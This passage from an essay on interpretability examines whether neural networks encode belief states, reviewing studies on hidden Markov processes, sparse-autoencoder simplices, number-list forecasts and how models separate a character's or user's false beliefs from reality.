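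For the coins, a suitable change of basis turns the lead back into probabilities. For some processes no change of basis can do this, because a small generalised HMM generates them but no finite HMM does. Some of these have a small quantum model. The hidden states of an HMM are mutually exclusive, like the 0 and 1 of an ordinary bit. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, has a continuum of states of certainty, and most pairs of them are not mutually exclusive. These states form the surface of a sphere, and uncertain states fill the inside. Researchers call a process "post-quantum" if a finite generalised HMM can generate it but no finite quantum system can. The labels "quantum" and "post-quantum" describe models of the data. The data are ordinary strings of tokens, and the networks run on ordinary computers.

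Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested what networks learn from such data. They used four processes: Mess3, two quantum processes called Bloch Walk and FRDN, and a post-quantum one called Moon. For each process, they trained a transformer and three kinds of recurrent network on eight-token strings. They joined the activations from all layers at the last token and fitted a linear map from them to the predictive vectors of the smallest generalised HMM. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of map from the activations of untrained networks, and another to the states of a classical approximation that remembers only the last three tokens.

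The trained networks matched the smallest generalised HMM much better than the untrained ones did. For Bloch Walk, the error in this match fell by more than 80% early in training, while the fit to the classical approximation stayed poor. The researchers also compared the angles between pairs of decoded vectors with the correct angles. For the smallest generalised HMM, the R² was between 0.99 and 1.00 on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. For the classical approximation, it was 0.42 to 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon. But as with the distances for RRXOR, the researchers measured the angles after fitting the map, so the high R² values are mostly another measure of how good the fit was.

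The published matrices show what a network has to track in each process, and it is simpler than the names suggest. Bloch Walk has four tokens, 0 to 3, and its predictive vector has two varying numbers, *x* and *z*. The chances of the next token being 0 or 1 are about 0.25 + 0.069*z* and 0.25 − 0.069*z*, and the chances of 2 or 3 are the same with *x* in place of *z*. At the start, all four tokens are equally likely. Seeing a 2 raises the chance of another 2 to 0.269, but if a 0 then follows, the chance of a 2 drops to 0.232. Since *x* and *z* can be calculated from the next-token distribution, a network that encoded only that distribution would pass this test, as it would with Mess3.

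In the Moon process, which has tokens a, b and c, a single running score determines the predictive vector once the first a has appeared. Each a resets the score to zero, each b adds 1, and each c subtracts about 0.69. When the score is *s*, the vector is proportional to (eˢ, −1 − *s*, −1). The score can take infinitely many values, so a machine with a finite number of separate states cannot store it exactly, but a dial similar to the mechanical counter in the coin game could.

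FRDN is the best test of whether the networks keep more than a next-token forecast. It has only two tokens, a and b, so the forecast is a single number, while the predictive vector varies in three dimensions. No linear probe could recover the vector from the forecast alone, yet the trained networks' activations matched it well. However, each a also resets this process, so after the first a, the vector depends only on how many b's have followed the latest a. This leaves few cases to distinguish in a string of eight tokens.

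Riechers and colleagues write that neural networks easily find these representations where no finite classical circuit would suffice. None would suffice for the processes themselves, which run forever, but a large enough finite HMM could match the probabilities of every eight-token string. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that training tends to arrange activations along the few dimensions of the smallest linear description, even when that description can't be read as probabilities of hidden states.

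Simplex, the research organisation that Shai and Riechers founded, says that these more general belief states are harder to interpret because they are not ordinary probability distributions, but that they play the same computational role as the belief states of an HMM. If so, a vector can play that role without assigning probabilities to hidden states. The vector in a network trained on Mess3 can be read as assigning such probabilities, but its usefulness for prediction does not depend on that reading.

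### What every description has in common

Computational mechanics can avoid an arbitrary choice of hidden states by treating all pasts that give the same predictions as one state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, call these states causal states. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions on the process, the machine built from them is the unique smallest one that predicts as well as possible. For the fair coin, every past gives the same predictions, so a single causal state replaces Left and Right.

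Causal states are unique because they are defined by the data alone, but for the same reason they need not correspond to anything in the process that produced the data. In the game with swapped coins, "coin A comes next" is not a causal state, because even an endless run of heads would raise its probability to only about 0.87, so no past makes it certain. The game has infinitely many causal states, each a class of pasts together with the prediction they share. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) defines a "prediction mapping" from causal states to distributions over future sequences.

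Riechers gave a related reply when Filan asked whether different processes could lead to the same fractal. Riechers said the generative structure can be represented in many ways, but "it's all the same stochastic process", and the process is what matters. More precisely, Riechers and colleagues state that the predictive vectors of a process's smallest models are unique up to a linear transformation, which doesn't change how the vectors combine.

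With the coins, for example, the predictive vector after two heads is about 1.4 times the vector after one head, minus 0.4 times the vector before any flips. The same relation holds for every column in the table above. The lead starts at zero, so after two heads it is about 1.4 × 0.48, or 0.67. The relation also holds for the probability of every future string.

Riechers and Elliott (2025), in *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models*, use such combinations to build a standard description of any process with a finite model. They pick a short list of reference pasts by a fixed procedure and describe every other past by its weights on those. Two models generate the same process exactly when they lead to the same standard description. For the coins, the reference pasts could be "nothing yet" and "heads", and the state after two heads would be (−0.4, 1.4). This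 description is enough to predict the flips without referring to the coins.

These results answer the complaint that belief states are arbitrary, because researchers can check, without choosing a presentation, whether a network has learned the process correctly. But if only the process matters, a network can learn it perfectly without singling out any particular account of what produced the data.

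### Expectations about tokens and hypotheses about the world

Every correct description of the data gives each future string the same probability, given the past. So if a network encodes a predictive vector and uses it, there is a good case that it has expectations about coming tokens, such as a 0.64 chance that the next flip is heads. These expectations are about something definite, and later tokens can count for or against them.

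The case that a network has hypotheses about a world behind the tokens is weaker. The simplest account of the data does not always identify a single hidden world for the network to represent. "Next coin" and "latest coin" need equally many states, and the smallest description of Bloch Walk is not a list of possible states of the world.

The same problem affects claims that a network represents separate agents. Ehrlich and colleagues proved that any process made of two streams of symbols could have come from two agents responding to each other. Finding a separate belief state for each agent therefore does not show that the network believes there are two agents. Keeping the states separate is useful whether or not two agents exist, because it takes fewer dimensions, as it did with the five parallel processes.

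On some theories of mental content, the actual source of the training data would settle what the states are about. The data alone could narrow the choice if they included reports on the hidden state. Suppose the person sometimes announces which coin is in hand. After a single heads, the chance of hearing "A" is 0.74, not 0.80, so the probability for the next coin is now also the probability of hearing a particular word. Once the person has said "A", the observer knows which coin comes next, so "coin A comes next" is now a causal state.

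Ordinary text is full of such announcements, because people often write about the things their words depend on. This gives a language model far more information than a string of coin flips would. But the model still learns to predict what the announcer will say, and if the announcer sometimes lies, the chance of hearing "A" is no longer the chance that the coin is A.

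## Belief states in models of ordinary text and number sequences

In the experiments on small transformers, researchers could calculate the correct belief state because they had written the HMM themselves, but nobody has written one for English. Three studies from 2026 try to address this problem. Jerpelea, in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable of known form to otherwise ordinary prose. Levinson, in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched an existing language model's activations for the shape that belief states would form. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, in *The Shape of Beliefs*, prompted existing models with lists of numbers from a source they controlled.

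### A hidden variable planted in English prose

Jerpelea generated the prose with Gemma-2-2B, an open Google language model, and influenced what it wrote using a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, here of about 16,000. Many of these directions, usually called features, are associated with a recognisable topic, style or kind of word. Jerpelea picked eight unrelated features and added one of them to the model's residual stream at every token, strongly enough to shift its choice of words but not to spoil the text.

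The hidden variable is which of eight features was active. Jerpelea arranged the features on a ring. After each token, the active feature stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each feature stayed active for 20 tokens on average. The steered model, called the teacher, generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens this way.

An observer who can run the teacher can calculate the exact posterior. Jerpelea recomputed the teacher's internal state from the plain text at every token, so earlier steering could affect later tokens only through the words on the page. The matrix for token *x* therefore has the entries

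T(x)ᵢⱼ = Tᵢⱼ · Pⱼ(*x* | text so far),

where Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from feature *i* to feature *j*, and Pⱼ is the probability the teacher gives to *x* when steered along feature *j*. From there, the update is the same as for the coins. This ideal observer's best guess is right 76.2% of the time. It cannot do better because each token carries so little evidence. Jerpelea's estimate is 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token, which adds up to 1 or 2 nats over a typical stay, roughly enough to multiply the odds of the right feature by three to seven.

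Jerpelea then trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters only on this text. A linear probe on the student's best layer recovered the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49. The feature with the highest decoded probability was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. This is well short of the toy results, but the student had to learn English and the effects of the eight features together, without seeing the teacher's probabilities.

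In some toy processes, a probe did about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. Jerpelea's first control makes that unlikely here, because a student trained on unsteered text from the same teacher gave a low R². The probe still identified the active feature more often than chance, since the eight features also occur in ordinary writing.

The more damaging control is a student trained on text with the same eight features and the same average stay, but where each switch could lead to any of the other seven features. Its training text had no ring, yet on the ring documents it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. Most of the original result therefore doesn't depend on learning the HMM that Jerpelea planted. The result isn't necessarily spurious, because the uniform-jump student would also benefit from inferring which feature is active, and an ideal observer of its training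 text would keep a posterior over the same eight states. But a fading tally of recent evidence for each feature might do nearly as well as a posterior, and the R² doesn't rule that out.

Only the remaining 0.08 could come from the ring. Suppose feature 3 has been active and the next few words fit features 4 and 7 equally well. Someone who knows the ring will favour 4, because 7 is several steps away, while someone who expects uniform jumps has no reason to prefer either.

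Jerpelea checked this explanation on the "first dwell", the part of each document before the active feature first changes. Knowing the ring barely helps there, but a ring student that was simply better at recognising the eight features should still have been ahead. The two students' results matched, which is good evidence that the small advantage comes from knowledge of the transitions. This doesn't support the claim that the other 0.41 reflects Bayesian updating.

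Jerpelea also averaged the student's activations for each feature. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order, but this could have reflected the previous feature, which was always a neighbour. With only first-dwell tokens, the obvious ring disappeared. Jerpelea then searched for a plane in which the averages trace a circle in ring order, and found one that explained 38% of their variance, more than for any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The true order did not stand out in either control. The effect is modest, since a circle explains about 29% of the variance when averaged over all orders. It suggests that the student represents features as more alike when one tends to follow the other. This similarity is a relation among the eight features and does not show how probable each one is at a given moment. Jerpelea did not intervene on the student's activations, so it is unknown whether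 the student uses any of this structure.

### A search for triangles in Gemma-2-9B

Unlike Jerpelea, Levinson had no correct posterior to compare with, and so looked for a shape instead. If a network linearly encodes probabilities over three hidden states, the activations that encode them fill a triangle, as they did for Mess3. With four states, they fill a tetrahedron. These shapes are called simplices.

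Levinson took the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and grouped those whose directions lie in the same few dimensions. Levinson then fitted simplexes to each group's contribution to the residual stream as the model read web text. Thirteen groups, with 4 to 26 features each, looked enough like a triangle or tetrahedron to test further. A language model read passages that fell near the corners and labelled them. It labelled one group's corners as third, first and second person, and another's as instructional text, promotional text and metadata. The method also recovered all five independent parts of the toy process, with a mean R² of 0.61.

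A triangle can also appear without a belief state. Suppose a network has three features, one each for first-person, second-person and third-person text, and each switches on when that kind of text appears. The activations will cluster at three points, with some in between where two features overlap, and a triangle will fit them well even if the network isn't assigning probabilities to three possibilities. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact because the features cover different regions of one space, like tiles.

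To detect a belief state, Levinson used the three weights that give a point's position in the triangle. In a belief state, these weights would be the probabilities of the hidden states, so together they should predict the next token better than any single feature does. For the 50 tokens whose log-probabilities varied most, Levinson compared predictions from the weights with predictions from the best single feature in the group, testing points near the corners separately from points in the interior. The interior matters more because a belief state there would spread its probability across the hidden states.

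Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one test.

| Group | Suggested meaning of the corners | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | Content words, function words, specialised vocabulary | pass | pass | not eligible |
| 512_229 | Simple, formal and complex phrasing | pass | pass | not eligible |
| 512_471 | Simple, formal third-person and instructional text | fail | pass | not eligible |
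| 512_504 | Function words, nouns, predicates | fail | pass | not eligible |
| 768_596 | Third, first and second person | pass | fail | 0.419 |
| Three random groups | none | fail | fail | 0.150 to 0.358 |

The random groups are the controls, made by shuffling features into groups and keeping the only three that passed the same geometric screening. One table caption says that a random group passed the interior test, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because the table gives all three a p-value of 1.00 and the abstract and conclusion both say that none passed. Still, there are only three controls, and two of them have 47 and 51 features, far more than any of the real candidates.

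The test does not rule out tiling for the five groups, although Levinson concludes that it does. A position in a triangle consists of two independent numbers and a single feature supplies only one, so the position could predict better than any single feature even with pure tiling. In the example with three separate features, the position would reveal which of the three was on, while each feature alone would reveal only whether it was on itself. A fairer test would compare the prediction from the position with a prediction from all the features in the group. Levinson also fitted straight lines to the logarithm of a token's probability, whereas in the theory the probability itself is a weighted average over hidden states, so a real belief state might do worse on this test than it should.

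Levinson singles out the grammatical-person group, 768_596, because it also responded best to steering. The experiment pushed the model's activations towards one corner and let the model continue the text, and another language model then judged whether the continuation matched that corner's label. The group scored 0.419, but a random group scored 0.358, and these are the best scores over several ways of steering. A group needed at least two recognisable corners to qualify, and 768_596 was the only one of the five groups that had passed a predictive test to meet this requirement. That is partly why it is the only group where the predictive and steering evidence agree.

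This group looks more like tiling than like a belief state. At each corner, a single feature accounts for at least 97% of the activity. Automatic descriptions of those three features mention programming terms, charitable organisations and conversational phrases, so "grammatical person" is a doubtful name for what they have in common. In the interior, the three weights predicted the next token no better than a constant would, with a mean R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best single feature. The evaluator almost never recognised the second-person corner, even in unsteered text. Without that corner, only a line from third person to first remains, and Levinson had excluded two-cornered shapes from the search because they are no different from an ordinary linear feature.

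The predictive results are stronger for 512_181 and 512_229, where the position in the triangle carries information in both regions, but it is unclear what that information is about. Levinson suggests that 512_181 may combine several overlapping distinctions. The only group with high-confidence corner labels, which covers instructional, promotional and metadata text, failed both tests. So the search has found combinations of features that help to predict Gemma's output, but it has not yet found a clear case of probabilities over a hidden variable that anyone can name.

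### Lists of numbers

In number sequences, the hidden variable is easy to identify. Sarfati and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, with lists such as "533,460,689,432", drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The model's vocabulary has a token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so its next-token distribution after a comma can be read directly as a forecast of the next number. After about 100 numbers, the forecast closely matched the distribution that generated the list.

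When the researchers varied the source's mean from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth curve, and when they varied its standard deviation from 20 to 200, the activations moved along another. Similar curves appeared in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families. A set of linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy after the first layer and 99% after the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs of higher means, because the curve changes direction.

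This bend affects steering. The usual method takes the average activations for a mean of 300 and for a mean of 700, and adds a fraction of the difference between them to the model's activations. Adding half the difference centred the forecast on 500, as intended, but made it much too wide. Following the curve instead also centred the forecast on 500, but kept the standard deviation near 100.

Sarfati and colleagues say the straight route leaves the set of activations that the model normally uses. The wide forecast could instead reflect uncertainty between two sources. Even odds between a source with mean 300 and one with mean 700, each with standard deviation 100, give a forecast with mean 500 and standard deviation √(100² + 200²), or about 224. If the activations encoded probabilities linearly, the halfway point would represent this uncertainty, and each point on the curve would represent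 near-certainty about a single mean. Two separate humps in the steered forecast would support this reading, while one broad hump would count against it.

In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest a mean of 700. The forecast quickly centred on 700, but its standard deviation jumped and took about 300 more numbers to return to 100. When the source kept switching back and forth, the model adapted faster each time.

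### A wide forecast and an uncertain mean

*The Shape of Beliefs* calls what the activations encode a "posterior" over the mean and standard deviation. In the coin game, the posterior over coins was different from the forecast of the next flip, and the same distinction applies here. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call uncertainty about a quantity such as the mean *inference uncertainty*, and uncertainty about the next observation *predictive uncertainty*. For a list of numbers with unknown mean μ, the law of total variance connects them:

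Var(next number) = E[Var(next number | μ)] + Var(E[next number | μ]).

The first term is the spread the numbers would have even if the mean were known, and the second is the uncertainty about the mean. Suppose an observer knows that the source has a standard deviation of 100 but starts with no idea of its mean. After *n* numbers, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of 100/√*n*, and the forecast has a standard deviation of 100√(1 + 1/*n*).

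| Numbers seen | Uncertainty about the mean | Spread of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 141 |
| 4 | 50 | 112 |
| 25 | 20 | 102 |
| 100 | 10 | 100.5 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 100.05 |

By the time Llama's forecast has settled, an ideal observer would know the mean to within about 10, and the width of the forecast would come almost entirely from the scatter of the data. The curve for standard deviations from 20 to 200 therefore tracks how scattered the numbers are, and a wide forecast does not imply that the model is unsure of the mean.

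No one can infer uncertainty about the mean from a single forecast. One observer might be certain that the mean is 500 and the scatter is 100, while another thinks the scatter is 60 and is unsure of the mean, with a standard deviation of 80 around 500. Since 60² + 80² = 100², they make identical forecasts for the next number. If that number is 700, the first observer still predicts 500 for the one after, while the second predicts 628.

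Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, make this point in general and propose having the model write many long continuations of the list as a remedy. The first observer's continuations would all average close to 500, while the second's averages would scatter around 500 with a standard deviation of 80, and the distribution of those averages is the missing posterior. Falck and colleagues applied tests based on this idea to models of the time, including Llama 2 and GPT-4. On coin-flip data, the results were mostly consistent with Bayesian inference over short continuations but not over longer ones, and the failures were clearer on normally distributed numbers. Those models are now old, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

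Sarfati and colleagues studied forecasts and the activations that produce them. They define the curve for a given mean and standard deviation as the activations that the rest of the network turns into that forecast. Their experiments therefore show that the model encodes a forecast with an accurate centre and width. To show that it encodes a posterior over the mean, they would need to find something in the model that differs between a list of 20 numbers and a list of 1,000 with the same average and scatter. The two lists lead to nearly the same forecast, but new numbers should change the model's estimate of the mean much less after the longer list.

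The switch from 300 to 700 comes closer to such a test because it shows how the forecast responds to surprising data. Sarfati and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer who assumes that a single source produced the whole list. After 300 numbers from the new source, this observer would predict a mean of only 392 with a standard deviation of 196. Llama adapted far faster, so the researchers conclude that it does not behave like this observer.

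An observer who allows for a change of source would also adapt quickly, so the result does not show that the model departs from Bayes' rule in general. The slow narrowing of the forecast also fits such an observer. Uncertainty about the new mean could not explain the slow narrowing, since after 30 numbers it would raise the forecast's standard deviation only from 100 to about 102. But a 5% chance that the next number will come from the old source raises the standard deviation to 133 and moves the mean of the forecast only to 680. Such an observer would hold a posterior over which source is active, not over the value of a mean.

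There is also an account with no posterior in it. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *Density estimation with LLMs*, studied how the forecasts of LLaMA-2, Gemma and Mistral changed over the first 200 numbers of a list. They found that kernel density estimation could imitate much of this behaviour. The method places a small bump on every number seen so far and averages the bumps:

p(x) = (1/*nh*) Σᵢ K((x − Xᵢ)/*h*),

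where the Xᵢ are the numbers seen, K is the shape of the bump and *h* its width. Liu and colleagues let the width and shape change as the list grew, and these two adjustable quantities were enough to follow LLaMA-2's forecasts closely. A smoothed histogram of this kind has a mean and a standard deviation, but nothing in the calculation represents how uncertain either one is. Sarfati and colleagues cite this work, and their evidence does not exclude it. They do point out that the forecast looks like a bell curve before the numbers themselves do, which suggests a built-in expectation of normal data. Averaging bumps also pushes forecasts towards a bell shape, though, so this does not settle the matter.

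### Letters from a hidden Markov model

Balcells and colleagues went further by prompting ready-made models with data whose hidden states cannot be fully inferred from the forecast. They gave six models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, 20,000-letter strings generated by 40 HMMs. The models had to infer the pattern from the prompt alone. Their predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² that ranged from 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and the HMM.

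The clearest evidence comes from two of the four families of HMMs, Wing and Strata. For these, the activations predicted the belief state better than the exact next-letter probabilities or their logarithms could, so the models must hold some information about the hidden state beyond their prediction of the next letter. High R² values alone would be less convincing, because activations on strings with little or no long-range structure also gave surprisingly good fits.

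They also inserted the activations for a chosen belief state at the last ten positions of the prompt. Doing this in the final third of the layers moved the model's output close to the forecast implied by that state, while inserting an unrelated belief state did not. In another experiment, they changed the belief state in a direction that does not affect the next-letter forecast. The change carried through to later layers, but they could not establish whether it affected predictions of letters after the next one, so that part of the test suggested above for Zero-One-Random remains unresolved.

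These are the best results so far for belief states in models trained on ordinary text. But the strings were not ordinary text, and nobody has shown that the same models track hidden states this way when given a novel or a news report.

### What the hidden variables are about

Each of the hidden variables in these studies could appear in a proposition.

| Hidden variable | A proposition about it | What settles whether it is true |
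|---|---|---|
| Planted feature | "Feature 3 was active when the teacher wrote this word" | How the text was produced |
| Grammatical person | "This passage is in the first person" | The words of the passage |
| Register | "This passage gives instructions" | The words and purpose of the passage |
| Mean of a list | "The source of these numbers has a mean of 500" | The process behind the list |
| State of an HMM | "The process is in state 2" | The program that emits the letters |

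The propositions about person and register are about the text itself. As with the instruction manual earlier, a model could get them right without any belief about whether the text is true. The belief states in *Stories in Space* (2026) are a little closer to ordinary subject matter because they concern the emotions in a story, as measured by asking models for ratings. But the truth about those emotions is still determined by the story.

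The planted feature is a fact about the world in a limited sense, because Jerpelea's program added a particular vector at a particular moment. But its only effect was to make some words more likely. Like being in state SR in the Zero-One-Random process, it gives the student nothing to be right or wrong about except the words that follow.

The mean of a list could describe something outside the text. In the experiment, the numbers came from a random number generator, so the mean was only a setting in a program. If they had been daily readings of a river's height, a posterior over the river's average height would look much more like a set of credences about the world. But if the gauge read 50 centimetres too high, a river that averaged 500 centimetres would produce a list that averaged 550. A model that predicts the list well would have to track 550, and the numbers would contain no evidence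 that this is wrong about the river.

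## Text whose author believes something false

Mistaken writers put errors into their text, just as a faulty gauge puts errors into a list of river levels. A model that predicts their text well has to predict those errors.

### A flat-earther's next word

Suppose that five in a hundred writers are flat-earthers, and that a passage opens with words that are 100 times as likely to come from a flat-earther as from anyone else. An observer who knows this can apply Bayes' rule:

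P(flat-earther | opening) = (0.05 × 100) / (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.84.

The passage then reaches "The Earth is". If flat-earthers continue with "flat" 97% of the time and other writers do so 1% of the time, the probability that the next word is "flat" is

0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.01 = 0.82.

The belief state is 0.84 for "flat-earther" and 0.16 for "other writer", and the forecast probability that the next word is "flat" is 0.82. Both the belief state and the forecast are correct, and neither is a credence about the Earth's shape. A geographer and a flat-earther who knew the same facts about writers would calculate the same numbers, because the calculation does not use the Earth's shape. If the next word is "flat", the probability that the writer is a flat-earther rises to 0.998, but the geographer learns nothing about the Earth's shape.

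Adding the Earth's shape to the list of hidden states would not change this. If the share of flat-earthers and their habits would be the same whatever the Earth's shape, the words of this passage cannot change the observer's probability that it is flat. Other text could, such as flight times between Sydney and Santiago, which depend on the Earth's actual shape as the honest weather diary depended on the rain. A model that learned to predict those times might well represent a round Earth. It should still give "flat" a probability of 0.82 after this opening, so we could not tell from that forecast whether it represents a round Earth.

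*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small experiment of this kind, which trained a recurrent network on an imaginary encyclopedia. Equal numbers of A-, B- and O-type authors wrote the encyclopedia, each writing whole articles in line with their own beliefs. Of the new articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. Given the start of an article, the network could infer the author's type and continue accordingly. These results don't identify any one type's beliefs as the network's own.

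### What a character believes and what is so

Stories often require a model to keep a character's false belief separate from the facts of the story. In one example from BigToM, a dataset that tests whether models can work out what people think, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

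Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, paired each story with a statement about the matter in question, such as what the pitcher contains. They fitted one linear probe to decode whether the statement was true from the protagonist's point of view, and another to decode whether it was true from that of an omniscient observer, whom they call the oracle. They tested 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families.

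The oracle probes approached 100% accuracy within the first layers of most models. The protagonist probes reached only about 80% for Llama-2-13B and 60% for Pythia-12B, and their accuracy peaked in the middle layers. Their accuracy generally fell when the researchers added ten random tokens to the statement or included an irrelevant statement from another story. It also generally fell when the researchers specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which they had expected to help. The oracle probes stayed at about 95% or above with the same changes.

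The oracle probe has a much easier job than the protagonist probe, so comparing their results doesn't show that models represent facts well and other people's beliefs poorly. The swap happens in both versions of the story, so the oracle probe's right answer depends only on whether the statement names the new milk or the old one. Even with a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the oracle probe reached 95% accuracy. When Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels for the protagonist probes as a control, accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the probes were not just memorising examples, but they could still be using a shallow cue that correlates with the correct labels.

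Bortoletto and colleagues also tried to improve the models' answers. They averaged the difference in activations between correct and incorrect completions of the same stories, and added this average to the model's activations while it answered new questions. With the best setting, the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat answered both versions correctly rose from 47% to 91%. They interpret the added vector as the direction for taking someone else's perspective. However, accuracy also rose from 84% to 97% on the versions where the protagonist's belief was true, which require no change of perspective, so the vector may partly just make correct answers more likely.

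### One slot for belief and reality

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model finds a character's belief in its activations. As it reads, the model links each character to an object and the object's state. When asked about a character, it looks back to retrieve the right state. If the text says that one character can see another, the model uses a further lookback to retrieve what the observed character did and update the observer's beliefs.

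In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) examined what happens when a belief conflicts with the facts. Their prompts contain two sentences in random order, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "In reality the cup is red". The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". Steele and colleagues call the two points of view "frames".

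A small set of directions in the activations, called the value slot, controls the colour in the answer. When the component along these directions was copied from a prompt with a different colour, the model gave that colour instead. Directions fitted on questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well on questions about reality, and vice versa. Across both cases, the directions kept 95% of their original effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B, against about 3% for random directions. So the slot holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

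The model chooses the frame at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took activations from a prompt about a different object and colour, and copied a few directions from them into the last token of the question. When they copied the directions for the belief frame, the answer switched from red to blue, the colour Anna believes the object is, and never to the colour in the other prompt. They call these directions a router because they select which value the model reads out. Reality has a separate router, and in the three main models, swapping one router for the other produced at most 16% of the correct router's effect. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%.

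The intervention results are stronger than the probe results because they show that the models use the directions. They establish that the models can keep two answers separate and select the one that fits the question. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states involved is a belief.

Their companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), tests whether models treat belief specially by comparing "Anna believes the cup is green" with eight other ways to introduce an alternative to reality, including a painting, a film, a dream, the past and a hypothetical. The researchers fitted directions that made a model report the colour from a hypothetical instead of the real one, then applied them to the other types. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, average transfer was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B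 and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Belief was no more separate from the hypothetical than from the other types. The models therefore seem to store "what Anna believes" in much the same way as "what the painting shows", although a painting has no attitudes.

### When the user is wrong

A cup invented for a prompt has only the colour the prompt gives it. But when a user states a false belief about the real world, the model may have learned information in training that contradicts it. In an example from *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a user says they believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, then asks whether they believe it. The right answer is yes, but GPT-4o said this could not be determined.

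According to Nature Asia's summary of the published study, newer models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. For beliefs attributed to a third person, as in "Mary believes that", accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, so the models' difficulty with users' false beliefs is not a general inability to separate beliefs from facts.

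In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) found that models' accuracy depends heavily on wording. They gave ten open models 1,000 statements, half of them false, in 18 phrasings. The correct answer was always that the user held the stated attitude. Averaged over the models, accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones after "I vaguely remember", and 28 points lower after "I believe". After "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

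The reversal makes sense if the models are judging whether the user is right. Someone who doubts a false claim is right to do so, and the models readily confirm the doubt. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. They checked whether the claim was true in about 43% of sampled responses, and on false claims those responses were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. For four phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while telling them to check facts lowered it to 37%. The models can evidently report the user's belief, but by default they often judge whether the claim is true instead.

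Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, studied the opposite failure, where a model gives up a correct answer because the prompt contradicts it. They told 18 models falsehoods such as "The capital of France is London" in 19 different ways, then asked whether London was the capital and whether Paris was. They counted only facts that the model got right without the false statement. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", emotional appeals and appeals to authority persuaded the models most. Claims hedged with "might" persuaded them least, and reports of someone else's belief also had little effect. Larger models generally gave way less often, except in the Qwen3 family. Most models fine-tuned to follow instructions also gave way less often.

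A model's answer about what is true therefore depends partly on what the prompt presents as true and partly on what the model learned in training. The experiments with cups remove the influence of what it learned, so they are good tests of how a model keeps frames separate but poor tests of what it takes to be true about the world.

### The model's own view or the narrator's

Researchers have interpreted the "reality" side of these experiments in two ways. On the own-view reading, when a model represents the facts separately from a character's belief, its representation of the facts shows its own view of them. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used oracle and protagonist probes before Bortoletto and colleagues did, and its title suggests this reading. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly treats the omniscient reader's belief as the model's,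 and concludes that models can appreciate that the protagonist's belief "is different from theirs".

On the narrator reading, "reality" is only what the text's narrator presents as true. A reader of the Sherlock Holmes stories knows that Watson is wrong when he believes Holmes is dead, and knows this without believing that Holmes ever existed.

Some evidence supports the own-view reading. Steele and colleagues found that when the question was "The cup is", with no mention of Anna or reality, the models gave the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases. People also normally state their own beliefs without a preface and mark other people's with words such as "Anna thinks". But a narrator's plain statements have no preface either, so the narrator reading also predicts that the models will give the real colour by default.

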